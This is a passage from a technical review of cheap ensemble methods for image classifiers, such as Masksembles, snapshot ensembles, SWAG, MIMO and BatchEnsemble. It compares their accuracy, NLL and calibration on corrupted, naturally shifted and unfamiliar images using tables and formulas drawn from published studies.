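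At S = 1 all masks are the same, and the ensemble is a single network. The overlap between masks is one third at S = 2 and one fifth at S = 3. As S grows, the members approach complete separation. If S stays fixed and the number of masks grows without limit, the method becomes dropout.

If the 256-channel layer from above keeps its total width and uses four masks with S = 2, each member keeps 128 channels, as in the packed ensemble, and uses a quarter of the 589,824 weights. But if the masks are random, any two members share about a quarter of their weights, and about (3/4)⁴ = 32% of the layer's weights belong to no member. The packed ensemble has the same number of weights, but each one belongs to exactly one member.

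Durasov and colleagues tested Masksembles with four members on CIFAR-10-C, using a 16-layer ResNet and 19 corruptions at five severities. Accuracy and ECE were about the same as a deep ensemble's and consistently better than dropout's, even though they had tuned the dropout rate. This version was 2.3 times as large as one network. When they kept the total size fixed, reducing the overlap between members still improved calibration on corrupted images.

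On ImageNet they kept the size of a ResNet-50. The results on ordinary images show what the members gave up:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71 | 0.07 |
| Dropout | 69 | 0.03 |
| Masksembles, overlap 0.7 | 72 | 0.03 |
| Masksembles, overlap 0.3 | 71 | 0.02 |
| Masksembles, overlap 0.2 | 70 | 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 74 | 0.02 |

With an overlap of 0.3, Masksembles kept all of the improvement in ECE but none of the improvement in accuracy. On corrupted ImageNet images, its ECE was similar to the deep ensemble's from S = 2 upwards. Durasov and colleagues did not report NLL, so it is unclear how much of the ECE improvement temperature scaling alone could have provided.

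### Separate weights in a smaller space

The experiments of Laurent and colleagues allow a comparison of these designs on the same network, because they also tested Masksembles and a form of MIMO. Their MIMO setting was ρ = 1. If ρ has the meaning that Havasi and colleagues gave it, all heads always trained on the same image, which makes this in effect a multi-head network. For ResNet-50, the retained shares of the NLL gain were:

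| Method | What the members share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO, ρ = 1 | all hidden layers | 19% | 15% | 23% |
| Masksembles | some channels in every layer | 48% | 38% | 16% |
| Packed-Ensembles | no weights | 99% | 105% | 68% |

Packing kept by far the largest share on all three datasets, even though it had fewer weights than the other two methods on CIFAR. On ImageNet-R it had about twice as many weights as they did, which makes that comparison less fair. Masksembles' accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 23.5% to 21.2%, which may explain its low share there. The Masksembles results for ResNet-50x4 are unusable because several values, including the NLL, are identical to BatchEnsemble's, probably because of a copying error.

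BatchEnsemble would be the most interesting comparison, since it shares nearly all weights but keeps every member at full width. In these tests it reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, almost 12 points below the single network. Laurent and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to keep training stable, and other studies obtained much better results, so this comparison does not show whether packing is better than a well-trained BatchEnsemble. In Zamyatin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C tests, however, BatchEnsemble kept only 22% of the NLL gain because its full-width members hardly differed from one another.

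On this evidence, narrow members with separate weights keep more of the benefit of ensembling than full-width members that share weights, provided that the narrow members are nearly as accurate as the full network. On CIFAR-100, they were with ResNet-50 but not with ResNet-18. Members may not need to be completely separate, since sharing the first one or two layers did no harm in Lee and colleagues' tests. Sharing those layers and packing the rest would leave more weights for the layers where members need to differ. Whether that would also work under shift depends on how often corruption already distorts the output of the first layers.

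## Can one training run supply several useful members?

Packed ensembles train narrow members side by side. A snapshot ensemble instead uses full-width copies of one network, saved at different points in a single training run, that share no weights. This reduces only the training compute, since every member still needs its own storage and its own pass for each prediction.

### A learning rate that restarts

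The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. It usually starts high and falls in stages, so that the network first explores and then settles. Copies saved during such a run make poor members, because the early ones are inaccurate and the late ones are almost identical. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, therefore divide the run into M cycles and let the learning rate fall from its highest value to almost zero in each of them. If the run has T steps, the rate at step t is

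$$\alpha(t)=\frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,L)}{L}\right)+1\right),\qquad L=\lceil T/M\rceil$$

where α₀ is the highest rate and L is the number of steps in a cycle.

Suppose a cycle lasts 50 epochs and α₀ is 0.1. The cosine is 1 at the start, so the rate is 0.1. The rate falls to about 0.085 after a quarter of the cycle, 0.05 halfway through, about 0.015 after three quarters, and close to zero at the end. By then the network has settled into a solution, and we save its weights as a snapshot. The rate then jumps back to 0.1, which pushes the network away from that solution, and the next cycle begins.

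Six such cycles take 300 epochs and produce six snapshots. The ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of the last m:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}p_{M-i}(y\mid x)$$

Huang and colleagues use the last snapshots because these have trained longest and tend to make the fewest errors.

### Continuing the run or starting afresh

Huang and colleagues trained all methods for the same number of epochs. On the CIFAR datasets, ResNets trained for 200 epochs in five cycles of 40. DenseNets, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, trained for 300 epochs in six cycles of 50.

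There were two control methods. One saved copies at equal intervals during a run with an ordinary learning rate. The other used the same cycles as a snapshot ensemble but gave the network new random weights at the start of each. These fresh restarts amount to a deep ensemble whose members have only a fifth or a sixth of the usual training time. The error rates on ordinary test images, in per cent, were:

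| Network and dataset | Single network | Copies from an ordinary run | Fresh restarts | Snapshots, α₀ = 0.1 | Snapshots, α₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 6.66 | 5.73 | 5.32 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 28.02 | 26.97 | 24.54 | 25.55 | 24.19 |
| ResNet-110, Tiny ImageNet | 46.50 | 43.69 | 42.60 | 40.54 | 39.40 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 4.52 | 3.57 | 3.44 |
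| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 19.25 | 19.30 | 18.38 | 18.12 | 17.41 |

With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, snapshots lowered the error from 28.02% to 24.19%. Fresh restarts, which reuse no weights, lowered it to 24.54%, achieving about nine tenths of that improvement. On CIFAR-10, however, fresh restarts raised the error from 5.52% to 6.66%, while snapshots lowered it slightly to 5.32%.

These results reflect a trade-off between diversity and convergence. Starting from fresh weights makes the members more different, but each trains for only 40 epochs. On CIFAR-100, where a single network is often wrong, averaging removes more errors than the short training adds. On CIFAR-10, a single network makes fewer errors, so averaging removes fewer than the short training adds. Each snapshot builds on the training in all earlier cycles, which makes it more accurate but also more like the others.

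Whether snapshots or fresh restarts do better depends on the training budget. When Huang and colleagues trained a 40-layer DenseNet on budgets of 60 to 300 epochs, fresh restarts got worse much faster than snapshots as the budget shrank. With a large enough budget, fresh restarts become an ordinary deep ensemble, which Huang and colleagues concede eventually does better than snapshots.

A higher restart learning rate moves the network further from its last solution, which probably makes the snapshots more diverse. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 snapshots did better than fresh restarts only when this rate was high enough. With α₀ = 0.1, the snapshots had an error of 25.55%, worse than fresh restarts.

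The number of cycles matters less. With 300 epochs in total, a 40-layer DenseNet had an error of 22.92% on CIFAR-100 with two cycles, 21.89% with eight and 22.16% with ten. On ImageNet, with only 90 epochs, two cycles lowered ResNet-50's error from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three lowered it only to 23.96%. Huang and colleagues suspect that 30-epoch cycles are too short for such a large dataset.

Huang and colleagues found that a snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as two fully trained separate networks. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) later reported more favourable results with a larger network. Five snapshots of ResNet-28-10 reached 96.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 82.1% on CIFAR-100, using roughly the training compute of one network. These accuracies are close to those Havasi and colleagues obtained with MIMO on the same architecture. But these results are again on ordinary test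 images, and Huang and colleagues reported only error rates, not calibration.

### Members from one path or one region

A training run can also supply members whose weights are closer together than those of snapshots. One method for this came from research on the loss landscape, the training loss as a function of all the network's weights. If two networks start from different random weights, the loss is high on the straight line between their trained weights. But curved paths also connect them, along which the loss stays low and the network's predictions change considerably.

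Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, based fast geometric ensembling (FGE) on this finding. The network first trains in the ordinary way for most of the run. The learning rate then falls and rises in short cycles, so that the network moves through a region of low loss without losing much accuracy. If u is the position within a cycle, from 0 to 1, the rate is

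$$\alpha(u)=\begin{cases}(1-2u)\,\alpha_1+2u\,\alpha_2 & u\le \tfrac12\\ (2-2u)\,\alpha_2+(2u-1)\,\alpha_1 & u>\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

FGE's learning rate falls linearly from α₁ to α₂ and then rises again in each cycle. FGE saves a member in the middle of the cycle. Zuchniak (2022) notes in *Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles* that both the learning rate and the test error are lowest at that point. A typical setting uses 160 epochs of ordinary training, followed by four-epoch cycles between rates of 0.05 and 0.0005. This produces ten members in 200 epochs, while ten snapshots with 40-epoch cycles take 400.

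Cyclical stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses the same cosine schedule as snapshot ensembles, but it aims to sample weights in proportion to their probability given the training data. MCMC methods achieve this in the long run by moving randomly through the possible weights. The cyclical version uses the high learning rate at the start of each cycle to reach a new region. Near the end of the cycle, it adds random noise to the updates and saves several sets of weights from that region. Members from the same cycle are therefore likely to be more alike than members from different cycles.

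SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, keeps the learning rate constant after ordinary training and records how the weights move. It fits a normal distribution to these weights and draws members from it. In a simplified form, a member's weights are

$$\theta=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i v_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

where μ is the average of the recorded weights and the vectors v_i are the main directions in which they varied. One can draw as many members as one likes, but all of them lie around the same average. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses only μ, which gives one network and no separate predictions to average.

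### Do members from one run make different predictions?

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks from the same run with networks from different random starts. They trained two small convolutional networks and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and repeated some tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Checkpoints from one run had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from different starts had weights with a cosine similarity near zero, and their predictions differed much more.

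They also sampled weights around a finished network by moving in random directions, applying dropout, and drawing from two normal distributions similar to SWAG's. Some of these samples lay far from the original network in weight space, yet their predictions stayed close to the original's. As with BatchEnsemble, the distance between two members' weights does not reliably indicate how differently they predict.

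Raw disagreement can mislead too, because a less accurate network disagrees more with any good one. Fort and colleagues therefore calculated what to expect in two extreme cases. Let a* be the accuracy of a reference network, a that of a second network, and C the number of classes. If the two make independent errors, they disagree on a share

$$d_{\max}=a^*(1-a)+(1-a^*)a+(1-a^*)(1-a)\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

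of the test images. The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the third covers images that both get wrong in different ways. In the other case, the second network only copies the reference and changes some answers at random. Then

$$d_{\min}=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

With ten classes, if the reference has 90% accuracy and the second network has 85%, the two values are 23.3% and 5.6%. The second network could thus disagree with the reference on 5.6% of the images without having learned anything different.

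At the same accuracy, networks trained from different random initializations disagreed with the reference network more than any network sampled around it did. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks. Even separately trained networks disagreed less than they would have if their errors were independent.

These experiments are less conclusive about snapshot ensembles, because the learning rate fell during training and never jumped back up, as it does in snapshot training to help the model leave one solution and find the next. Huang and colleagues mixed the weights of the last snapshot with those of earlier ones and found that the test error rose in between for most pairs, which suggests that the snapshots were separate solutions. The snapshots' predicted probabilities were also less correlated than those of copies of the model saved late in an ordinary run.

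Fort and colleagues tested the effect of restarts by training an 18-layer ResNet with cyclical MCMC from three random starts, with three cycles of 50 epochs each. They compared members from different cycles with separately trained networks. Cyclical MCMC did well in absolute terms, but the separate networks were significantly more diverse on both CIFAR datasets. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the shared starting weights. In another of their experiments, changing the starting weights made networks differ more than changing the order of training examples did, which supports this explanation.

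The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still explains the success of deep ensembles this way, and describes the solutions as separated by barriers of high loss. Such barriers lie on the straight line between two solutions, but the curved paths described above go around them.

### How many separate networks is one run worth?

Ashukha and colleagues measured the value of these methods with their deep ensemble equivalent (DEE). To calculate it, they trained 128 separate networks for each of their architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 50 on ImageNet. For a method with k members and deep ensembles of size l, the score is

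$$\mathrm{DEE}(k)=\min\left\{\,l\ge 1:\ \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{deep}}(l)\le \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{method}}(k)\right\}$$

Both NLLs are values after temperature scaling, and interpolation between whole numbers allows scores such as 2.2.

On ImageNet, an ensemble of five ResNet-50 snapshots had an NLL of 0.865, compared with 0.938 for a single network and 0.823 for five separate ones. The snapshots retained 63% of the improvement from five separate networks, but their DEE was only 2.2, meaning their NLL was only slightly better than that of two separate networks.

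The CIFAR columns below give the lowest and highest scores over four architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-110, ResNet-164 and ResNet-28-10) on both datasets. Dropout has results for only the first and last of these:

| Method | DEE of 10 members, CIFAR | DEE of 100 members, CIFAR | DEE of 50 members, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 1.9–5.4 | 6.2–100 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical MCMC | 1.6–3.3 | 4.1–28.2 | – |
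| FGE | 1.7–4.4 | 2.9–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 1.5–4.2 | 2.0–6.0 | – |
| Dropout | 1.0–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 | – |

With ten members, the four single-run methods matched ensembles of 1.5 to 5.5 separate networks. Snapshot ensembles and cyclical MCMC kept improving on CIFAR as members were added, presumably because each cycle can reach a new solution. FGE and SWAG, which stay in one region, improved much less after the first ten members. The snapshot score of 100 comes from ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, where Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the separate networks had not trained long enough.

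Small snapshot ensembles could do worse than one fully trained network. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ResNet-110 snapshots had an error of 4.85%, compared with 4.69% for a single network, though the snapshots took 200 epochs in total and the single network took 300.

Garipov and colleagues report that FGE did better than snapshot ensembles on CIFAR-10 for every architecture and amount of training they tried. They compared the methods at equal amounts of training, whereas the table compares them at equal numbers of members, so the results don't conflict. In the tests of Ashukha and colleagues, 200 epochs were enough for five snapshots or ten FGE members. With that amount of training, FGE scored higher than snapshots with all the ResNets and slightly lower with VGG-16. FGE therefore makes better use of training time in most of these cases, while snapshots make better use of storage and prediction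 time.

On average, snapshot ensembles, FGE and cyclical MCMC matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with two to five times fewer training epochs. However, they needed many more members, so prediction took up to 25 times as much computation. Snapshot ensembles can also need more training than a deep ensemble that performs equally well. A hundred snapshots of ResNet-110 took 4,000 epochs, enough to train 13 separate networks, but on CIFAR-100 they performed only as well as a deep ensemble of 6.2 networks. Ashukha and colleagues reused the original papers' settings and warn that a poor choice of learning rate or cycle length can remove the advantage.

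They also found that test-time augmentation is a strong alternative that needs no extra training. It averages one network's predictions over several randomly cropped and flipped versions of an image. On ImageNet, one ResNet-50 with 50 such versions had an NLL of 0.805 after temperature scaling, the same as ten separate networks without augmentation. Fifty snapshots had an NLL of 0.830.

### What happens under shift

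Few studies directly test snapshot ensembles and FGE on corrupted or unfamiliar data. Ashukha and colleagues deliberately left such data out of their study. Thuy and Benoit's industrial test is one of the few that include unfamiliar objects, and in that test snapshots did worse than BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble. Most of the evidence under shift concerns SWAG and related methods, and much of it comes from corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

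Fort and colleagues compared five members from each method on CIFAR-10-C. Separately trained networks differed most, and their lead over samples from around one solution was larger on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. On photographs of house numbers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.384 for separate networks, 0.153 for copies from one run, and only 0.087 and 0.034 for samples from the two normal distributions. Members from one run therefore differed less than half as much as separate networks. These values are not comparable with the epistemic uncertainties in other studies because the formula adds up the members' contributions.

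One would therefore expect SWAG to keep little of the deep ensemble's benefit under shift. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) nevertheless reports these results for CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, where MultiSWAG is an ensemble of several SWAG runs from different starts:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | Retained share, accuracy | Retained share, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.9 | 1.494 | 0.217 | 0% | 0% |
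| Dropout | 62.9 | 1.312 | 0.141 | −136% | 33% |
| SWAG | 69.6 | 0.927 | 0.018 | 16% | 102% |
| Deep ensemble | 73.3 | 0.937 | 0.075 | 100% | 100% |
| MultiSWAG | 72.8 | 0.841 | 0.082 | 89% | 117% |

A single SWAG run matched the deep ensemble's NLL and had a much lower ECE, but it achieved only 16% of the ensemble's accuracy gain over a single network. SWAG evidently corrected the single network's overconfidence without correcting many of its wrong answers. A well-chosen temperature might correct much of the same overconfidence, but a temperature fitted on ordinary images is often too low under shift. SWAG reached the right level of confidence without using corrupted images.

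*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) reports a much less favourable result for SWAG on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At severity 1, SWAG had an NLL of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the single network and 0.50 for the deep ensemble. At severity 2, the values were 1.21, 1.40 and 0.80. SWAG achieved about 15% and 32% of the deep ensemble's NLL gain over the single network, and only about an eighth of its ECE gain at either severity.

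Severity alone probably does not explain the gap between 32% and 102%. The single network in the less favourable test had about as high an NLL at severity 2 as the other study's had at severity 5, so SWAG had just as much overconfidence to correct. The learning rate at which SWAG collects weights may be part of the reason. A higher rate spreads the weights further apart, which should make the members less alike and the averaged prediction less confident. Neither result establishes how SWAG compares with a deep ensemble in general.

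MultiSWAG has the most consistent results, but it needs as many training runs as a deep ensemble. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, tested it with a 20-layer ResNet on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They drew 20 members from each of ten runs and compared them with a deep ensemble of ten networks. MultiSWAG had better NLL, especially under strong corruption, where its ECE was also better. However, it averaged 200 predictions per image, compared with ten for the deep ensemble.

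MultiSWAG's extra predictions do not explain all of its advantage. Wilson and Izmailov also tested MultiSWA, which keeps only the averaged weights of each run and so makes ten predictions, like the deep ensemble. MultiSWA also had a better NLL than the deep ensemble, which suggests that averaging weights within a run produces better members. Fort and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10-C that sampling within a run and training from several starts each improved accuracy and the Brier score, and that the two worked best together.

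Combining SWAG runs can also overcorrect their overconfidence. In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a single SWAG run's confidence was about one percentage point above its accuracy at severity 5, while MultiSWAG's was about eight points below its accuracy. A temperature that raises confidence would have helped MultiSWAG.

More recent methods train one parent network and then turn copies of it into members. *Prune and Tune Ensembles* (2022) removes different connections from each copy and trains the copies a little further. It reports better results on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR images than other ensembles that use about as much training. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) adds random noise to the parent's weights instead. On CIFAR-10-C, its accuracy was higher than a single network's at every severity and similar to a standard ensemble's. On ordinary images, it trailed the standard ensemble much more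 in calibration than in accuracy. SWAG showed the reverse at severity 5, where its calibration improved but its accuracy barely did, so accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to a single-run ensemble's calibration.

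## How much of the benefit survives on corrupted and naturally shifted images?

Most of the papers discussed so far introduce one method and test it with their own network, training schedule and images, so their results are hard to compare. Havasi and colleagues compared several methods when they introduced MIMO, and tested all of them on corrupted images. Their comparison dates from 2020, but it covers many of the designs described above and measures them against the same deep ensemble.

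### Six methods on corrupted images

Havasi and colleagues trained ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, starting from random weights. The deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble had four members, and the multi-head network had three. MIMO and TreeNet had three members on CIFAR and two on ImageNet, where MIMO also repeated images with ρ = 0.6.

The single network and each member of the deep ensemble trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR and 90 on ImageNet. The cheap ensembles all trained for longer, with 250 epochs on CIFAR and 135 (BatchEnsemble) or 150 (the others) on ImageNet. The cells below give accuracy in per cent, NLL and ECE on the corrupted test sets:

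| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1 / 1.050 / 0.153 | 51.4 / 2.700 / 0.239 | 40.5 / 3.200 / 0.105 |
| Multi-head | 76.6 / 0.969 / 0.144 | 52.1 / 2.339 / 0.156 | 40.6 / 3.250 / 0.122 |
| TreeNet | 75.5 / 0.969 / 0.137 | 53.5 / 2.295 / 0.176 | 42.4 / 3.052 / 0.073 |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.5 / 1.020 / 0.129 | 54.1 / 2.490 / 0.191 | 41.8 / 3.180 / 0.110 |
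| MIMO | 76.6 / 0.927 / 0.112 | 53.7 / 2.284 / 0.129 | 43.3 / 3.030 / 0.106 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9 / 0.810 / 0.087 | 54.1 / 2.270 / 0.138 | 42.1 / 2.990 / 0.051 |

On CIFAR-10-C, for example, MIMO's retained share of the NLL gain is

$$R=\frac{1.050-0.927}{1.050-0.810}=\frac{0.123}{0.240}\approx 51\%$$

The same calculation gives these shares for the other methods and datasets:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, NLL | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, NLL | CIFAR-100-C, ECE | ImageNet-C, NLL | ImageNet-C, ECE |
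|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 34% | 14% | 84% | 82% | −24% | −31% |
| TreeNet | 34% | 24% | 94% | 62% | 70% | 59% |
| BatchEnsemble | 13% | 36% | 49% | 48% | 10% | −9% |
| MIMO | 51% | 62% | 97% | 109% | 81% | −2% |

MIMO kept the largest share of the NLL gain on all three datasets. BatchEnsemble kept the smallest share on both CIFAR datasets and little on ImageNet-C, but it kept 78%, 100% and 81% of the accuracy gain across the three. Zamyatin and colleagues also found that BatchEnsemble kept little of the NLL gain (22%) in their severity 5 test, but there it was less accurate than the single network.

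Havasi and colleagues also tested dropout, which reached only 68.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 42.6% on CIFAR-100-C. They used a single pass per image, so these results do not show what averaging many dropout predictions would achieve.

The tables contain no error bars, so small differences may be noise. The single ResNet-50 has an ECE of 0.039 on ordinary ImageNet images in one table and 0.032 in another. That difference is almost as large as the deep ensemble's ECE gain on these images, from 0.039 to 0.031. BatchEnsemble's NLL gains are 0.030 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.020 on ImageNet-C, while the 95% interval for its NLL in the five runs of Zamyatin and colleagues was ±0.16. Results at severity 5 probably vary more than averages over all severities, but it is unclear whether BatchEnsemble's 10% and 13% differ from zero.

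### Gains from members that hardly differ

The multi-head network is a useful control because its heads hardly ever disagreed on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so averaging them should help little. On CIFAR-100-C, it still kept 84% of the NLL gain, although its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. Most of the NLL improvement probably comes from lower confidence.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Assuming this holds for both networks, we estimate that average confidence on CIFAR-100-C was about 75% for the single network and 68% for the multi-head network.

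Lower confidence helps more on corrupted images because the network makes more mistakes there. An image adds 6.9 to the summed NLL if the network gives the right class a probability of 0.001, and 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The single network was wrong on 20% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images and 49% of corrupted ones, so there were many more such losses to reduce on the corrupted images. This would explain why the multi-head network kept only 20% of the NLL gain on ordinary CIFAR-100 images.

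MIMO's share of 97% on CIFAR-100-C is therefore weak evidence of how well its members work as an ensemble. The multi-head network achieved 87% of MIMO's NLL improvement on CIFAR-100-C and 66% on CIFAR-10-C. Both networks trained for 250 epochs, while the deep ensemble's members trained for 200. If the longer training or some other setting caused part of the improvement, a deep ensemble trained the same way would also have done better, and all the retained shares would be lower. Fitting a temperature for every method on uncorrupted images would have helped separate the two effects, but Havasi and colleagues report no such results.

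The retained share on ordinary images is also a poor guide to the share under corruption. For NLL, the two compare as follows:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeNet | 2% | 34% | 47% | 94% | 138% | 70% |
| BatchEnsemble | 36% | 13% | 65% | 49% | −2% | 10% |
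| MIMO | 80% | 51% | 89% | 97% | 85% | 81% |

On the CIFAR datasets, corrupting the images lowered BatchEnsemble's share of the benefit and raised TreeNet's. MIMO lost much of its share on CIFAR-10 but none on CIFAR-100. Results on ordinary test images alone therefore don't show how much of the benefit a method keeps under shift.

### More accurate but no better calibrated

On ImageNet-C, MIMO was more accurate than the deep ensemble (43.3% against 42.1%), but its ECE was 0.106, almost the same as the single network's 0.105. The deep ensemble halved the ECE to 0.051.

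Estimated average confidence is about 51% for the single network, 54% for MIMO and 47% for the deep ensemble. Compared with the single network, MIMO's accuracy and confidence are higher by about the same amount, so the gap between them is about the same. The deep ensemble has higher accuracy and lower confidence than the single network, which makes its gap smaller.

In this test, MIMO behaved more like a better single network than an ensemble, and its ImageNet settings are a likely reason. With ρ = 0.6, its two heads often trained on the same image and could share features. If they made similar predictions, averaging would have lowered their confidence very little. MIMO's longer training may also have made both heads more accurate.

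The difference matters when people use the confidence as well as the predicted class, as in a system that accepts predictions with confidence above 80% and sends the rest to a person. MIMO would choose the right class more often than the single network, but its confidence would be just as misleading on average. MIMO kept 81% of the gain in NLL, but this difference is hard to see from the NLL because it depends on both accuracy and confidence.

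Accuracy and calibration diverge more clearly in a wider network. With twice as many filters, a single ResNet-50 reached 45.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, more than any method in the first table, but its ECE rose to 0.150. Adding MIMO to this network improved accuracy to 45.8% and NLL from 3.100 to 3.048, but ECE was still 0.147.

TreeNet was the only cheap ensemble that clearly improved calibration on ImageNet-C, keeping 59% of the ECE gain. It was also slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble. Each of its two members had its own copy of the last group of layers, so they may have differed more than MIMO's heads, but Havasi and colleagues did not measure disagreement on ImageNet.

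### New photographs instead of damaged ones

Natural shift comes from photographs taken or selected in a different way. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set that imitates the original one. ImageNet-A contains photographs that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 classified them wrongly, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Havasi and colleagues compared a single ResNet-50 with MIMO on all three:

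| Test set | Single, accuracy (%) | MIMO, accuracy (%) | Single, NLL | MIMO, NLL | Single, ECE | MIMO, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.2 | 77.5 | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 0.074 | 0.084 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.7 | 1.4 | 8.09 | 7.76 | 0.425 | 0.432 |

MIMO raised the score on ObjectNet, which has its own scoring rule, from 25.9% to 28.1%. It also raised scores slightly on two sets of video frames, from 29.9% to 31.8% on one and from 21.7% to 22.2% on the other.

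MIMO was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than the baseline network on both the ordinary test set and the new photographs in ImageNetV2. Both networks were 11.8 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the ordinary test set, so MIMO kept its advantage but was no less sensitive to the shift. This fits the finding of Abe and colleagues that an ensemble's performance under shift follows from its performance on ordinary data.

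MIMO's ECE was slightly higher than the single network's on both shifted sets, so accuracy and calibration also diverge on naturally shifted images, not just on artificially corrupted ones. The ImageNet-A results are weaker evidence because both networks misclassified almost every image.

Havasi and colleagues write that these experiments took a lot of compute, and they did not include a deep ensemble. Without one, we cannot calculate what share of a deep ensemble's benefit MIMO retains, or tell whether a deep ensemble would have improved calibration on ImageNetV2 as it did on ImageNet-C. They also list results for MIMO in the wider network, but the ImageNet-C values in that row are the same as those for the wider single network in their main table. This is probably a copying error, and it makes the row's other values less reliable.

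On the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, the packed ResNet-50 of Laurent and colleagues kept most of the deep ensemble's gain in NLL and ECE but little of its accuracy gain. On ImageNet-C, MIMO kept all of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain but none of its ECE gain.

*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) offers a broader comparison on natural shift, but its published results are of little use for ranking methods. The paper presents a software library with 83 ready-made experiments, which combine 19 methods with nine tasks. The ImageNet methods include BatchEnsemble, MIMO, dropout and deep ensembles. One figure shows the accuracy and ECE of eight methods on ImageNet, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, but Nado and colleagues deliberately omitted the legend to discourage readers from concluding which method is best. They refer readers to online leaderboards instead.

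The library also includes a medical task, detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. It provides dropout, deep ensembles and two methods that learn distributions over weights for this task, but neither BatchEnsemble nor MIMO. The tests on mammograms, tissue slides and satellite images described at the start likewise used ensembles of separately trained networks. They support using ensembles under such shifts but do not show how much of the benefit would remain with versions that need less compute or memory.

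### Industrial parts that the network has never seen

When images belong to none of the known classes, one can judge a model only by its uncertainty. Thuy and Benoit judged networks this way in their industrial study, using images of 15 machine parts. The networks learned to recognise five parts and had to treat the other ten as unknown.

The network was LeNet-5, a very small convolutional network with 80,865 parameters, trained from scratch on 5,100 grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. Thuy and Benoit tuned the settings for each type of cheap ensemble and averaged the results over five runs. BatchEnsemble started from random signs, and MIMO repeated images with ρ = 0.3. The results on the five familiar parts were:

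| Method | Members | Accuracy (%) | NLL | Retained share, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.72 | 0.1047 | 0% |
| Snapshot ensemble | 8 | 97.15 | 0.1048 | 0% |
| MIMO | 3 | 96.63 | 0.1057 | −2% |
| BatchEnsemble | 8 | 98.65 | 0.0504 | 89% |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 98.53 | 0.0440 | 100% |

Thuy and Benoit then mixed 1,500 images of familiar parts with 3,000 images of unknown ones. Accuracy on this mix can be at most one third if every prediction counts, but discarding uncertain predictions should raise accuracy on the rest. On their most certain predictions alone, the single network reached 45% accuracy and the deep ensemble 65%.

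BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold. MIMO roughly matched the deep ensemble and did better at strict thresholds, while snapshots did worse. With four members instead of eight, both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble lost five to eight percentage points at strict thresholds, but their accuracy on familiar parts hardly changed.

MIMO succeeded in this test mainly because each member became less certain on unknown parts, which raised the model's total uncertainty. Its epistemic uncertainty, which reflects disagreement between members, rose only slightly, while that of BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble rose substantially.

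To summarise how the members differ, Thuy and Benoit count how often a member predicts a different class from the ensemble. If this happens on a share d_in of the familiar images and d_out of the unknown ones, their score is

$$\mathrm{DQ}=\frac{2\,(1-d_{\text{in}})\,d_{\text{out}}}{(1-d_{\text{in}})+d_{\text{out}}}$$

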